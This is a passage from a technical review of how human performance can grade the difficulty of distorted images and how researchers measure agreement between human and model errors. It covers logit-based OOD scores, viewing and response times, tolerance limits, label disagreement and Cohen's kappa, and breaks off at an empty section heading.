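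Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong, in which case the corruption error is just the error rate. That is reasonable for comparing networks, since everyone divides by the same numbers. But the baseline's error rates don't provide a scale of difficulty, because another network would rank the distortions differently. AlexNet gets 82% of foggy pictures wrong and 72% of pixelated ones. VGG-11, another CNN, has published corruption errors of 84% for fog and 107% for pixelation, which work out to error rates of about 69% and 77%. Fog is therefore harder than pixelation for AlexNet but easier for VGG-11, and neither result shows which is harder for a person. Xu and colleagues object that this kind of normalisation replaces one arbitrary reference with another.

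Collecting human data isn't enough to grade a distribution shift. *LAION-C* (2025) introduces a benchmark of artificial distortions for models trained on web images, and measures how hard the distortions are for people in a laboratory experiment. But it plots the accuracy of the best person and the best model against each distortion's own intensity. The plots show whether people or models do better on mosaic pictures, but not which strength of mosaic is as hard as a given strength of another distortion.

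### From four accuracies to one score

Xu and colleagues use human accuracy as the reference. They take 14 of the 17 picture sets in model-vs-human and start with the seven undistorted conditions, such as full contrast or no rotation. Each of these has four observers, which gives a baseline of 28 accuracies. Each distorted condition generally has four accuracies to compare with that baseline.

They then convert every accuracy a into a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

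logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

An accuracy of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and a logit of 0. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1 and the logit is 2.20, and at 10% the logit is −2.20.

The accuracies need converting to logits because the score measures distance in standard deviations, which describe a group of values well only if the values spread fairly evenly on both sides of their mean. Accuracies on clear photographs lie near 100% and can't exceed it, so the outlying values are all on the low side. The Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether values could have come from a normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve), rejected this for the raw accuracies (p = 0.004) but not for the logits (p = 0.19), and two other tests agreed. With only 28 values, such tests can miss a moderate departure from the bell curve, so the logits are an improvement but may not be normal.

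The logit also gives more weight to changes near the ends of the scale. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% lowers it by 0.81, while a fall from 55% to 45% lowers it by 0.40. This makes sense for a measure of difficulty, since errors double in the first case and rise by only about a fifth in the second.

The last step is a standard effect size called Glass's delta:

OOD score = (mean logit in the distorted condition − mean logit on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation of the logits on undistorted pictures

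A score of 0 means that people do as well as they do on clear pictures, and the score becomes more negative as the pictures get harder. The 28 baseline logits have a mean of 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of 89.5%, and a standard deviation of 0.28. Accuracies within one standard deviation of the mean range from about 87% to 92%. The mean and standard deviation are enough to convert a human accuracy into a score.

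| Human accuracy | Logit | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| 89.5% | 2.14 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | −2.7 |
| 70% | 0.85 | −4.6 |
| 50% | 0 | −7.6 |
| 40% | −0.41 | −9.1 |
| 20% | −1.39 | −12.6 |
| 6.25% (chance) | −2.71 | −17.3 |

Suppose four people score 82, 74, 66 and 58% in one condition, an average of 70%. Their logits are 1.52, 1.05, 0.66 and 0.32, with a mean of 0.89. Subtracting 2.14 leaves −1.25, and dividing by 0.28 gives a score of −4.5. The table gives −4.6 for 70% because it converts the average accuracy directly, as though all four people had scored 70%.

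Many effect sizes divide by a spread that combines both groups. Xu and colleagues divide by the reference spread alone, so the unit is the same for every condition and a condition doesn't look easier just because people vary more in it. The four logits in the example have a standard deviation of 0.51. Dividing by that instead would shrink the score to −2.4 and make the condition seem about half as hard.

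A blur of 5 and a contrast of 10% seem about equally hard for people, which gives an approximate answer to the original puzzle. Xu and colleagues tested whether people beat chance in each condition, and the accuracies can be calculated from the p-values. If each test pooled the 640 answers that four people gave, accuracy was about 63% for the blur and 60% for the contrast, which gives scores of about −5.7 and −6.2. Xu and colleagues give a blur of 5, high-pass filtering at 1 and Eidolon I at 8 as settings that look very different but lower human performance by similar amounts.

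### Four regimes

Before grouping the conditions, Xu and colleagues tested which distortions detectably changed human accuracy. They compared the observers' accuracies in each of the 65 distorted conditions with the 28 baseline accuracies, using the Mann–Whitney U test, which depends only on the order of the values. At a 1% significance threshold, with a correction for the number of tests, they could not distinguish seven conditions from the baseline: sketches, rotations by 90 and 270 degrees, two weak settings of Eidolon I, and the weakest settings of blur and phase noise.

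A test with four observers can easily miss a real difference, and four of the seven conditions would count as different at the more common threshold of 5%. The p-values also can't grade difficulty. Contrasts of 10, 5, 3 and 1% all have the same p-value, 0.00154 before correction, because it can't get any smaller once all four observers score below all 28 baseline accuracies, while the OOD score keeps falling beyond that point.

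People did better than chance (1 in 16) in 54 of the 65 conditions. The other 11 included a contrast of 1% and a blur of 40.

Xu and colleagues divided up the range in between by fitting a Gaussian mixture model to the scores of all conditions, including the undistorted ones. The model treats the scores as a mixture of several bell curves, each with its own mean, width and share of the conditions. Fitting it means adjusting these quantities until the observed scores are as probable as possible. They then assigned each condition to the curve most likely to have produced it.

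The program can't choose the number of curves in the same way, because a further curve never makes the fit worse. Xu and colleagues therefore used two criteria that penalise extra parameters, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc):

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

AICc = 2k − 2 ln(L) + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

k is the number of parameters, n is the number of scores, and L is the likelihood, the probability density of the observed scores under the fitted model. A lower BIC or AICc is better. Each added curve has three parameters, which are its mean, width and share. There are 65 distorted and seven undistorted conditions, so n is 72. A fourth curve must therefore raise 2 ln(L) by more than 12.8 to lower the BIC and by more than 8.1 to lower the AICc. Both criteria were lowest at four curves.

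Xu and colleagues named the four groups reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. The reference group contains undistorted pictures and some very mild distortions. In near-OOD, people are moderately less accurate. Far-OOD is a transitional range where accuracy falls quickly under some distortions and slowly under others. It includes pictures shown at 5% contrast. In extreme-OOD, people perform at chance. The grouping matters for comparisons with models because the ranking of model families by similarity to people changes between near-OOD and far-OOD.

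Xu and colleagues leave extreme-OOD out of those comparisons. People who can't recognise anything have to guess, so whether two of them miss the same picture is largely luck, and a model has no shared pattern of errors to match. Geirhos and colleagues had dropped conditions for the same reason, but their 20% rule is stricter. It excludes 20 of these conditions as too hard, although people still beat chance in nine of them. Both rules discard some information, since a model might recognise objects at a contrast of 1%. That would be a real difference from people, but accuracy alone would show it, without a measure of shared errors.

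The names of the regimes can mislead, because a condition in the reference range for people may still be far from what a model has learned. Human accuracy on sketches was indistinguishable from the baseline, but sketches are OOD for an ImageNet network. A subtler case comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which introduced a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Networks did worse on it than on the original test set. The researchers gave people the 5% of pictures in each set that the most networks had misclassified. People did no worse on the new pictures, averaging 0.8 percentage points higher than on the original ones. A scale built on human accuracy would show no shift here, although the networks had lost accuracy.

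### How steady is the scale?

With so few observers, each score is uncertain. If people vary as much in a distorted condition as on clear pictures, the mean of four logits has a standard error of 0.14, or half a unit of the OOD score. If they vary as much as the four people in the example above, the standard error is about 0.9 units. The gap of 4.5 units between 70 and 40% accuracy is much larger than either error, but the half-unit gap between a blur of 5 and a contrast of 10% could be due to chance.

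Some of the test results seem to be due to the small groups of participants. The weakest setting of Eidolon I differed from the baseline (corrected p = 0.0097), but the next stronger setting did not (p = 0.75). The noise experiment differed from the baseline even at a noise level of zero, so either its pictures were unusual in some other way or the four people who judged them were unusual.

The unit of the scale is also questionable, because it comes from the spread in one reference group. If another laboratory found the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.20, an accuracy of 70% would score −6.5 instead of −4.6. Much of the spread may also come from luck rather than from differences between people. Someone whose true accuracy is 89.5% will do a little better or worse than that in any one session, and with 160 trials this luck alone gives their logit a standard deviation of about 0.26.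 Luck mattered less in some of the undistorted conditions, which had up to 640 trials per person. Based on the trial counts that Geirhos and colleagues report, luck seems to account for roughly 60% of the variance in the reference group. With an unlimited number of trials, the same people and pictures would give a standard deviation nearer 0.175, and 70% would score −7.4.

Within a single study this does little harm. Every score involves the same subtraction and division, so a different spread would stretch or shrink the whole scale without changing the order of the conditions or the groups that the mixture model produces. Ranking the conditions by plain human accuracy gives almost the same order. Problems arise when someone compares scores from two studies, or applies the boundary between near-OOD and far-OOD to new data with a new reference group.

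One careless observer in the reference group could also widen the spread and pull every score towards zero. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (2024), a study of partly hidden objects, compared each of its 20 observers with others who had judged the same pictures. It removed outliers by Tukey's rule, which drops values far outside the middle half of a group. This suits the study because it uses human accuracy as an estimate of the best performance possible. In the OOD score, removing outliers would also narrow the spread and move scores away from zero, so it would be wise to report the scores with and without them.

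Logits become unstable near 0% and 100% accuracy. One more correct answer raises the logit by 0.70 for someone with 158 correct out of 160, but by only about 0.025 for someone with 80 correct. A perfect score has no finite logit, and the usual fix is to add half an answer to both the correct and the incorrect count. At the bottom of the scale, a person who guesses gets 10 of 160 right on average, but 7 or 13 would not be unusual, and those correspond to −18.7 and −16.3. Differences in score between conditions at chance therefore mean very little.

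The logit also doesn't account for guessing. With two possible answers instead of 16, people who recognised nothing would still be right half the time and would score −7.6 against the same baseline. People choosing among 16 answers would get that score if they recognised about half the pictures. Comparing scores between tests with different numbers of answers therefore requires correcting the accuracies for guessing first.

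The division into four regimes is less certain than the ordering of conditions. Almost any choice of severities would produce a group at each end, because accuracy stays near the baseline under weak distortions and falls to chance under strong ones. The boundary in the middle depends more on which settings the experimenters chose, and a few extra contrasts between 10% and 3% might have moved or removed it. Xu and colleagues provide some independent support for the regimes, finding that people's wrong answers were more alike within a regime than within a distortion type. But they concede that far-OOD is a more diffuse group than the other three, probably because few conditions fall in that range. They don't discuss the other weaknesses, which are the small number of observers, the dependence on one reference group, the behaviour of logits near the ends of the accuracy range, and the fact that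 a score belongs to a whole condition.

That last limitation matters when errors are compared picture by picture. People could average 50% in two conditions for different reasons. In one, everybody recognises the same half of the pictures and nobody recognises the rest. In the other, half the people recognise each picture. The OOD scores could be identical. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* estimates human accuracy for each image before averaging, which would distinguish the two conditions. Model-vs-human has too few observers for this to work well, because with four people per picture, each picture's accuracy can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

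## What other human measurements can grade difficulty?

With more observers per picture, researchers could use accuracy to grade individual hard photographs. But nearly everyone names most clear photographs correctly, and accuracy can't rank two photographs that both score 100%. Researchers have therefore also graded difficulty by how long people need to see a picture, how long they take to answer, how much the picture can be altered before they can't recognize it, and how much they disagree about the label.

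### Minimum viewing time

People make mistakes even on easy photographs if they see them briefly enough. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) used this to grade each photograph by its minimum viewing time, the shortest exposure at which at least half of the observers recognise the object.

The researchers chose 5,000 photographs of 50 kinds of household object, half from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, and cropped each one around the object. Participants saw a photograph for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 ms or for 10 seconds, followed by a mask, and then picked one of 50 names with no time limit. Nobody was supposed to see the same photograph twice, so each photograph needed 42 people, seven for each exposure time. The 2,647 participants worked through Mechanical Turk. After the researchers removed faulty images, they had 200,382 answers to 4,771 photographs.

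If two of seven people recognise a photograph at 17 ms, three of another seven at 50 ms, and six of another seven at 100 ms, its minimum viewing time is 100 ms, the shortest exposure at which a majority recognised it. This grade is rough because only seven people answer at each exposure. If 60% of all people could recognise the photograph at 50 ms, a random seven would still fall short of a majority 29% of the time. For a finer scale, Mayo and colleagues also counted the wrong answers among all 42 answers.

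On this scale, both datasets consist mostly of easy photographs, which account for nearly 90% of the score on such a benchmark. Their distributions of difficulty look similar, so ObjectNet's photographs, on which networks lose so much accuracy, are not noticeably harder for people. Mayo and colleagues warn that the usual way of building datasets is biased against hard images, because it keeps the pictures that several annotators quickly agree on.

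Why some photographs need a long look is less clear. The hard ones tend to have odd lighting, partly hidden objects or untypical examples of their class, but viewing time didn't correlate with existing human annotations for properties such as pose and lighting. Viewing time did correlate with three measurements on a ResNet-50. The network learned photographs with long viewing times later in training, reached its final label for them in a later layer, and failed on them after a smaller alteration. Together, these measurements sorted photographs into short, medium and long viewing times with only 47.7% accuracy, so they can't yet replace the human experiment.

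The online timings also have errors at the shortest and longest viewing times. In a laboratory check, 12 people judged 200 of the photographs on a fast monitor. Their accuracy at 17 ms was half that of the online participants, probably because many home screens keep a picture visible for about twice the intended time. With 10 seconds to look, the laboratory group was almost perfect and the online group was about 10 percentage points worse, which Mayo and colleagues attribute to distraction. Some photographs in the hardest group may therefore have been hard only for people who weren't paying attention.

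Extra viewing time helps only if the picture contains enough information. It helped with the rotated objects in Ollikka and colleagues' study, but a photograph at 1% contrast may stay unrecognisable however long people look, and would then have no minimum viewing time. Mayo and colleagues tested only undistorted photographs, so their results don't show how well minimum viewing time would grade the difficulty of blurred or noisy ones.

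### Response time

Experimenters can also leave the picture on the screen and measure how long people take to answer. In 1971, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two pictures showed the same object from different angles. Their response time rose linearly with the angle between the two views, so it graded the difficulty of the rotation.

Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave a related task to people and models in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*. Their benchmark, MOCHI, contains over 2,000 sets of three pictures. Two pictures in each set show the same object from different viewpoints, and the third shows a different object. Observers usually have to find the odd one out. The objects range from chairs and cars to invented shapes. More than 500 people completed 35,000 trials, about 17 per set, and had ten seconds to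 answer in the odd-one-out version.

People averaged 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model, a large vision transformer called DINOv2-G, reached 0.44. People took longer on the sets they got wrong more often, with a correlation of −0.52 between time and accuracy. Trials longer than ten seconds counted as errors, which may have strengthened this correlation a little.

Response time is noisier than accuracy. When Bonnen and colleagues split the participants into random halves, the halves' accuracies on each set correlated at 0.93, but their response times correlated at only 0.69. The standard correction for this noise would strengthen the correlation between time and accuracy to only about −0.6, so the two measures are related but not interchangeable.

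Response time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, partly because people choose how long to spend. A careful person and a hasty one can find the same picture equally hard but answer seconds apart. Bonnen and colleagues paid a bonus for good performance, which should have discouraged haste. Response time also includes the time it takes to compare the options and press a key. It probably stops tracking difficulty on the hardest pictures, since someone who sees nothing useful may guess and move on.

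Response times are useful for grading crowded scenes because they can reflect clutter and the size and number of objects, which Mayo and colleagues removed by cropping. *How hard can it be?* (2017) graded 11,540 photographs by how long people needed to decide whether a given kind of object was present. *Predicting Reaction Time to Comprehend Scenes with Foveated Scene Understanding Maps* (2025) describes an experiment with 277 scenes in which people pressed a key as soon as they felt they had understood what was going on. Because this time depends on each viewer's own standard of understanding, the researchers ran a second experiment in which the scene vanished after the viewer had made two or four eye movements, and they scored the viewer's description against reference descriptions.

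### The largest change people tolerate

Engineers often need a limit on how much fog or noise a vision system should handle, more than they need a ranking. One answer is as much as people can handle. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a requirement that a program can check.

They needed a common scale for alterations, because the same setting affects different pictures differently. Brightening a dark photograph may help, while brightening a pale one hides the object. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives in the altered version. The visual change is

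Δv = 1 − VIF

It runs from 0 (no loss) to 1 (complete loss), and is 0 if the alteration is invisible or improves the picture.

The correctness-preservation requirement is then

accuracy on altered pictures with Δv ≤ t ≥ accuracy on the original pictures

where t is the largest change that leaves human accuracy intact. A companion requirement, prediction-preservation, concerns whether the model keeps the same label after the alteration, right or wrong. Its limit comes from the point at which people's own labels begin to change. Nobody has to know the correct labels of the test pictures to check it, so it also suits pictures that a system meets in use.

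To find the limits, Hu and colleagues tested eight kinds of alteration on about 2,000 people. Five people saw each version of a picture for 200 ms and answered "car" or "not car". The researchers sorted the altered pictures by Δv and looked for the point where accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. For ImageNet photographs, this limit was 0.48 for colour jitter (random shifts in colour), 0.77 for contrast, 0.84 for frost and 0.98 for defocus blur.

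These limits differ by a factor of two, whereas they would be about equal if Δv measured difficulty for people. Δv is therefore a better severity setting but not a scale of human difficulty. The limits also depend on the task and the pictures. A coarse outline may be enough to tell a car from other things, and people might tolerate less blur if they had to choose among 16 categories. On the low-resolution pictures of CIFAR-10, the limit for frost was 0.61.

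Another weakness of the statistical definition is that the limit depends on how many people are tested. A larger experiment can detect a smaller loss of accuracy, so it would tend to give a lower limit even if human vision were the same. A more stable method would be to fix the tolerated loss in advance, at 2 percentage points for example, and estimate where people reach it.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met either requirement with 95% confidence, but some came very close. ResNet-50's accuracy at recognising cars was 99.5% on the originals and 99.1% on pictures with tolerable noise. The requirement compares a model's accuracy on altered pictures with its own accuracy on the originals, not with people's accuracy, so a model that was right on only a third of each set would pass.

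### A continuous benchmark

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), members of the same group later compared people and models across the whole range of change. They collected about 70,000 answers to altered pictures and 50,000 to originals from 7,718 people online. They tested 14 alterations, using the 16 categories and 200 ms exposure of the Tübingen protocol. For each alteration, they drew one curve of accuracy against Δv for people and one for each model. The area under a curve, which they call visually-continuous corruption robustness (VCR), is the average accuracy from no change to total loss.

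Two indices compare the curves:

human-relative index = 1 − (area where people lead) / (area under the human curve)

superiority index = (area where the model leads) / (area under the model's curve)

With glass blur, a standard ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 0.468, a human-relative index of 0.569 and a superiority index of 0.003, so people's average accuracy works out to about 0.82. Two indices are better than a single difference because a model can be less accurate than people under mild noise and more accurate under heavy noise. Three of the 21 models did this with Gaussian noise, overtaking people at a Δv above 0.85. None matched human accuracy over the whole range.

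The benchmark fills gaps left by ImageNet-C's five fixed corruption strengths. Shen and colleagues divided the range of Δv into 40 steps and counted a step as covered if it had at least 20 pictures. ImageNet-C covered 56% of the range for Gaussian blur and 33% for motion blur, while their own test sets covered 97% for both. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no pictures with a Δv below 0.5, and two versions of ResNet-50 swapped places in the ranking when milder noise was included.

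The average still gives equal weight to equal steps of a formula, even though those steps don't match how difficulty increases for people. Human accuracy stayed nearly flat under small changes and then fell quickly, at a point that varied with the alteration. VIF also works only for changes to pixels, so VCR can't grade rotations, whereas the OOD score can.

Shen and colleagues also found that the human curves for four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable, as were those for five kinds of blur. Within each group, an experimenter could save work by measuring people on one kind and reusing the curve for the others. The models' curves weren't interchangeable in the same way, since the most robust models performed better under heavy uniform noise than under heavy Gaussian noise.

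### Disagreement about the label

If people disagree about a picture even with unlimited time to look, the picture itself is probably ambiguous. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, measured this disagreement for all 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10. In their dataset, CIFAR-10H, 2,571 people each sorted 200 pictures into the ten categories, with no time limit. An obvious picture came up after every 20 trials to check that they were paying attention. The researchers excluded 14 people who failed too many of these checks, which left 511,400 answers, about 51 per picture.

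A common way to summarise disagreement is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of people who chose each label. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 bit if two labels split the answers evenly. Suppose 40 of 51 people call a picture a cat. If the other 11 all say "dog", the entropy is 0.75 bits. If their answers are spread over the nine remaining labels, it is about 1.4 bits. Accuracy is 78% in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish confusion between two animals from confusion among many labels.

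Entropy can also miss difficulty that accuracy would show. If all 51 people mistook the cat for a dog, the entropy would be 0, the same as if they had all been right. It is therefore best to keep the full set of answers, from which both measures can be calculated.

Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its pictures are only 32 pixels wide. People rarely disagree about sharp photographs of clearly different objects, so even 50 answers per photograph would provide little information about how difficult most of them are. Blurred or noisy photographs should produce more disagreement, which would make the method better suited to distribution shifts than to clear pictures.

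### Images that are trivial or impossible for models

A test also needs pictures on which the observers can differ. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) tested 11 very different models, including CNNs, a vision transformer and CLIP, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Of these images, 46.0% were "trivial" (at most one model got them wrong) and 11.5% were "impossible" (at most one got them right). Only the remaining 42.5% were of much use for telling the models apart. Wrong labels in the dataset explained only a small part of this pattern.

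Chance can't explain the pattern. In another experiment, Meding and colleagues trained 13 networks with different designs and settings, each right on roughly 69% of images. If all images were equally hard and the networks erred independently, all 13 would be right on about 0.8% of images. Instead, all 13 were right on 48.2% of them and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%.

When the researchers removed the trivial and impossible images, error consistency between models fell sharply, in many cases to nearly zero. They conclude that these images had hidden real differences between the models. That is plausible, but selecting images this way also lowers agreement. With only two models, removing every image that both get right or both get wrong would leave only disagreements. The effect is weaker with 11 models, but a fairer test would use one group of models to choose the images and measure error consistency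 in another group.

Researchers can also use human judgement to choose images by difficulty. Meding and colleagues showed people pairs of images, one trivial and one impossible, and asked which was easier for a network. People were right 81.4% of the time.

Test sets for comparing models with people should keep the images that every model gets wrong. These images don't help to rank the models by accuracy, but if people recognise them easily, they are direct evidence of a difference between people and models. Images that everyone gets right add little, so a good test set would contain fewer of them. Its results would be easier to interpret if researchers reported them separately for each level of human difficulty.

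### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What it grades | Does it work when accuracy is at ceiling? | Human answers collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (OOD score) | a condition | no | often 640 per condition |
| Minimum viewing time | an image | yes | 42 per image |
| Response time | an image or set of images | yes, but noisily | about 17 per set in MOCHI |
| Largest tolerated change | a type of distortion | no, it marks where the ceiling ends | 10,000 per distortion type for Hu and colleagues |
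| Label disagreement | an image | rarely | about 51 per image in CIFAR-10H |

Viewing time and label disagreement both suit picture-by-picture comparisons of errors, and their grades can be averaged to grade a whole condition. Viewing time works better for clear or mildly altered pictures, because people make errors after a short look that they would not make after a long one. Label disagreement is more suitable when the pictures stay ambiguous however long people look.

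Neither measurement is very expensive. Peterson and colleagues paid $1.50 for a session of about 15 minutes, or roughly $3,900 for the whole dataset and 39 cents per picture. Mayo and colleagues estimate that grading a sample of a few hundred images costs hundreds of dollars. Response times cost nothing extra in an experiment that already records clicks, although the 1,500 ms deadline in the Tübingen protocol would cut off the slowest answers.

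## How is agreement on which inputs fail measured?

To find out whether a person and a model fail on the same pictures, researchers have to compare their results one picture at a time. Psychologists who study hearing analyzed single trials this way decades before anyone applied the idea to neural networks.

### Molecular psychophysics

In many hearing experiments, a listener has to decide whether a burst of noise contains a faint tone. Evilsizer (2002) notes that researchers typically play each sample of noise only once and study average performance over many samples. In 1964 the psychologist David Green called this kind of average "molar". He wanted a "molecular" psychophysics, which would predict a person's response to each sound. Geirhos and colleagues recount in *Beyond accuracy* that Green also expected accuracy to stop being a good way to compare models of perception once the models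 became more advanced.

Researchers can predict single responses only if those responses depend on the particular sound, which they can check by playing the same sounds again. Isabelle and Colburn (1995), in *Binaural detection with reproducible narrow-band maskers*, had five listeners detect a low tone in 30 different samples of noise. Each listener's answers were fairly consistent and depended strongly on which sample they heard. Nixon and Bell (1971), in *Reliability of Ratings in an Auditory Signal‐Detection Experiment*, played 100 sounds, half of them with a tone, to four listeners on ten occasions. The ratings were more reliable when there was a tone. A listener could rate some sounds quite consistently and still not agree with the other listeners.

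Two observers can disagree because they hear the sounds differently or because each is inconsistent. Psychophysicists call this inconsistency internal noise because it arises in the listener, not in the sound. *A profile analysis model* (Berg, 1992) used trial-by-trial analysis to estimate both internal noise and the weight a listener gives to each component of a complex sound. Internal noise causes the same difficulty with pictures, but the usual measure of agreement between people and models does not account for it.

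### Error consistency

Geirhos and colleagues call this measure error consistency (EC). It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 that social scientists use to measure how well two raters agree when they sort the same items. In error consistency, the items are pictures, and the calculation uses only whether each observer was right or wrong on each one. It doesn't depend on the number of possible answers or on which wrong label an observer chose.

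The calculation starts with the observed agreement, o, which is the share of pictures that both observers got right or both got wrong. It then needs the expected agreement, e, which is the share on which they would agree by luck. If their accuracies are p1 and p2 and their errors are unrelated, they are both right with probability p1 × p2 and both wrong with probability (1 − p1) × (1 − p2), so

e = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

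κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Kappa is the observers' agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 if the observers miss exactly the same pictures, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they tend to miss different ones.

In the silhouette experiment in *Beyond accuracy*, ten people recognised objects from their black outlines with an average accuracy of 75%, while the network ResNet-50 reached 54%. Suppose a person and a model with these accuracies judge 200 silhouettes, with the following results.

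| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 89 | 61 | 150 |
| Person wrong | 19 | 31 | 50 |
| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

They agree on 89 + 31 = 120 pictures, so the observed agreement is 0.60. By chance, they would both be right on 81 pictures (0.75 × 0.54 × 200) and both wrong on 23 (0.25 × 0.46 × 200), for a total of 104 and an expected agreement of 0.52. Kappa is (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.17. This means they agree on 16 more pictures than expected by chance, out of a possible 96.

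With more than two observers, researchers calculate kappa for each pair and average the results. Ten people make 45 pairs.

Xu and colleagues calculate kappa separately for each distortion type and severity. Pooling sets of pictures that differ in difficulty can raise kappa even if errors within each set coincide only by chance. Suppose a person and a model are both right on 95% of mildly blurred pictures and 30% of heavily blurred ones, and their errors within each set coincide only by chance. Kappa is 0 for each set. If a researcher pools equal numbers of pictures from both sets, kappa rises to 0.45, only because both observers do well on the mild pictures and badly on the heavy ones.

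### The gap in accuracy

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected from two observers' accuracies alone, but it still depends on those accuracies. In the example, the person is right on 150 pictures and the model on 108. They agree most if the model is right only where the person is right. Both are then right on 108 pictures and both wrong on 50, which is an agreement of 0.79. In general, the highest possible agreement is 1 minus the difference between the accuracies. Kappa for this pair therefore can't exceed (0.79 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.56.

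Agreement also has a lower limit, which the pair reach if the model is right on all 50 pictures that the person misses. They then agree only on the 58 pictures that both get right, so agreement is 0.29 and kappa is −0.48. Two observers can reach a kappa of 1 only if their accuracies are equal, and −1 only if each is right on exactly half the pictures.

So a kappa of 0.17 looks less weak when the limit is 0.56. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that this limit affects the standard comparison between people and models. Two people usually have similar accuracies, but a person and a model often don't, so kappa between people has a higher limit. Part of the gap between human-human kappa and human-model kappa may therefore come from accuracy rather than from which pictures each observer misses.

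In *A signal detection framework for interpreting behavioral similarity*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) use signal detection theory, which treats a decision as a comparison between internal evidence and a criterion. They model two observers in tasks with two possible answers and ask how strongly the observers' evidence correlates from trial to trial, which they call decision variable correlation. Kappa rises with this correlation, but it also depends on how sensitive each observer is, where each sets the criterion and how common each answer is. With everything else constant, kappa falls as the difference between the observers' accuracies grows.

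A simplified version of their idea shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose an observer is right whenever their evidence for the correct answer passes a threshold, and the evidence of two observers correlates at 0.5. If both are right on 75% of pictures, kappa is 0.31. If one is right on 75% and the other on 54%, kappa is 0.27. With accuracies of 95% and 54%, kappa is only 0.08, even though the correlation is still 0.5. In this model, a moderate gap in accuracy lowers kappa only slightly, but a large gap can hide most of the similarity.

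Dividing kappa by its highest possible value would turn 0.17 into 0.30. In 2020, Veli Safak proposed a related correction that scales kappa between its lower and upper limits. Such a correction would avoid penalising a model twice for poor accuracy. But it gives a high score to a model that is rarely right if its few correct answers are on pictures that people recognise, so nobody should report it without the accuracies.

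### When an observer makes no mistakes

Kappa is undefined when both observers are right on every picture, because observed and expected agreement are then both 1 and the formula gives 0 divided by 0. This is reasonable, since there are no errors to compare.

The result is more misleading if only one of them is perfect. Suppose a person is right on all 200 pictures and a model on 108. They agree only on the 108 pictures the model gets right, so the observed agreement is 0.54. The expected agreement is 1 × 0.54 + 0 × 0.46, also 0.54. Kappa is therefore 0, and would be 0 whatever the model's accuracy. The same happens if one observer is wrong every time.

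A kappa of 0 usually means that two observers' errors are unrelated. But kappa can also be 0 because the person made no errors, in which case the test can't show whether the model would make the same errors as the person. Results on clear photographs are often close to this case. If a person misses two of 200 pictures, kappa depends almost entirely on whether the model also misses those two.

### Kappa as a share of copied results

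A kappa of 0.4, for example, is hard to interpret because kappa has no natural unit. Klein and colleagues give it one by imagining that one observer copies from the other.

Suppose a person is right on a share p of the pictures. For each picture, a model copies the person's result with probability c, which makes it right if the person is right and wrong if the person is wrong. The rest of the time it ignores the person and is right with the same probability p. The pair always agree on the copied pictures and agree on the others at the chance rate e. This gives

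o = c + (1 − c)·e

o − e = c·(1 − e)

κ = c·(1 − e) / (1 − e) = c

Kappa equals the share of results the model copies from the person, if its other results are independent of the person's. For example, if both are right on 75% of pictures, the expected agreement is 0.625. A model that copies 40% of the time agrees with the person on 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.625 = 77.5% of pictures, so kappa is (0.775 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.40.

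The copying model is only a way to make the amount of agreement easier to imagine. No model in these experiments copies, and two observers presumably agree because some pictures are harder than others for both of them. The imagined copying also covers only success or failure, so a model can copy a person's mistake about a cat and still give a different wrong name.

When the accuracies differ, the share of copied results has to be multiplied by a correction factor. If p1 is the accuracy of the observer who supplies the results and p2 that of the copier, the formula of Klein and colleagues becomes

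κ = c × 2·p1(1 − p1) / (p1 + p2 − 2·p1·p2)

For the pair with accuracies of 75% and 54%, the factor is 0.78 if the model copies the person, so a kappa of 0.17 corresponds to copying 21% of the results. If the person copies the model, the factor is 1.04 and the share is 16%. The share of copied results therefore has no single value for this pair, although kappa is the same in both directions.

The factor is always 1 if the observer whose results are copied is right half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend tests on which people are right on about half of the pictures, because kappa then equals the copied share whatever the model's accuracy. On other tests, a model's accuracy can affect kappa enough to change a ranking. Suppose one model is right on 54% of pictures and another on 90%, and each copies 20% of a person's results. If the person's accuracy is 75%, kappa is 0.16 for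 the weaker model and 0.25 for the stronger one. If the person's accuracy is 50%, kappa is 0.20 for both.

### How many pictures are enough?

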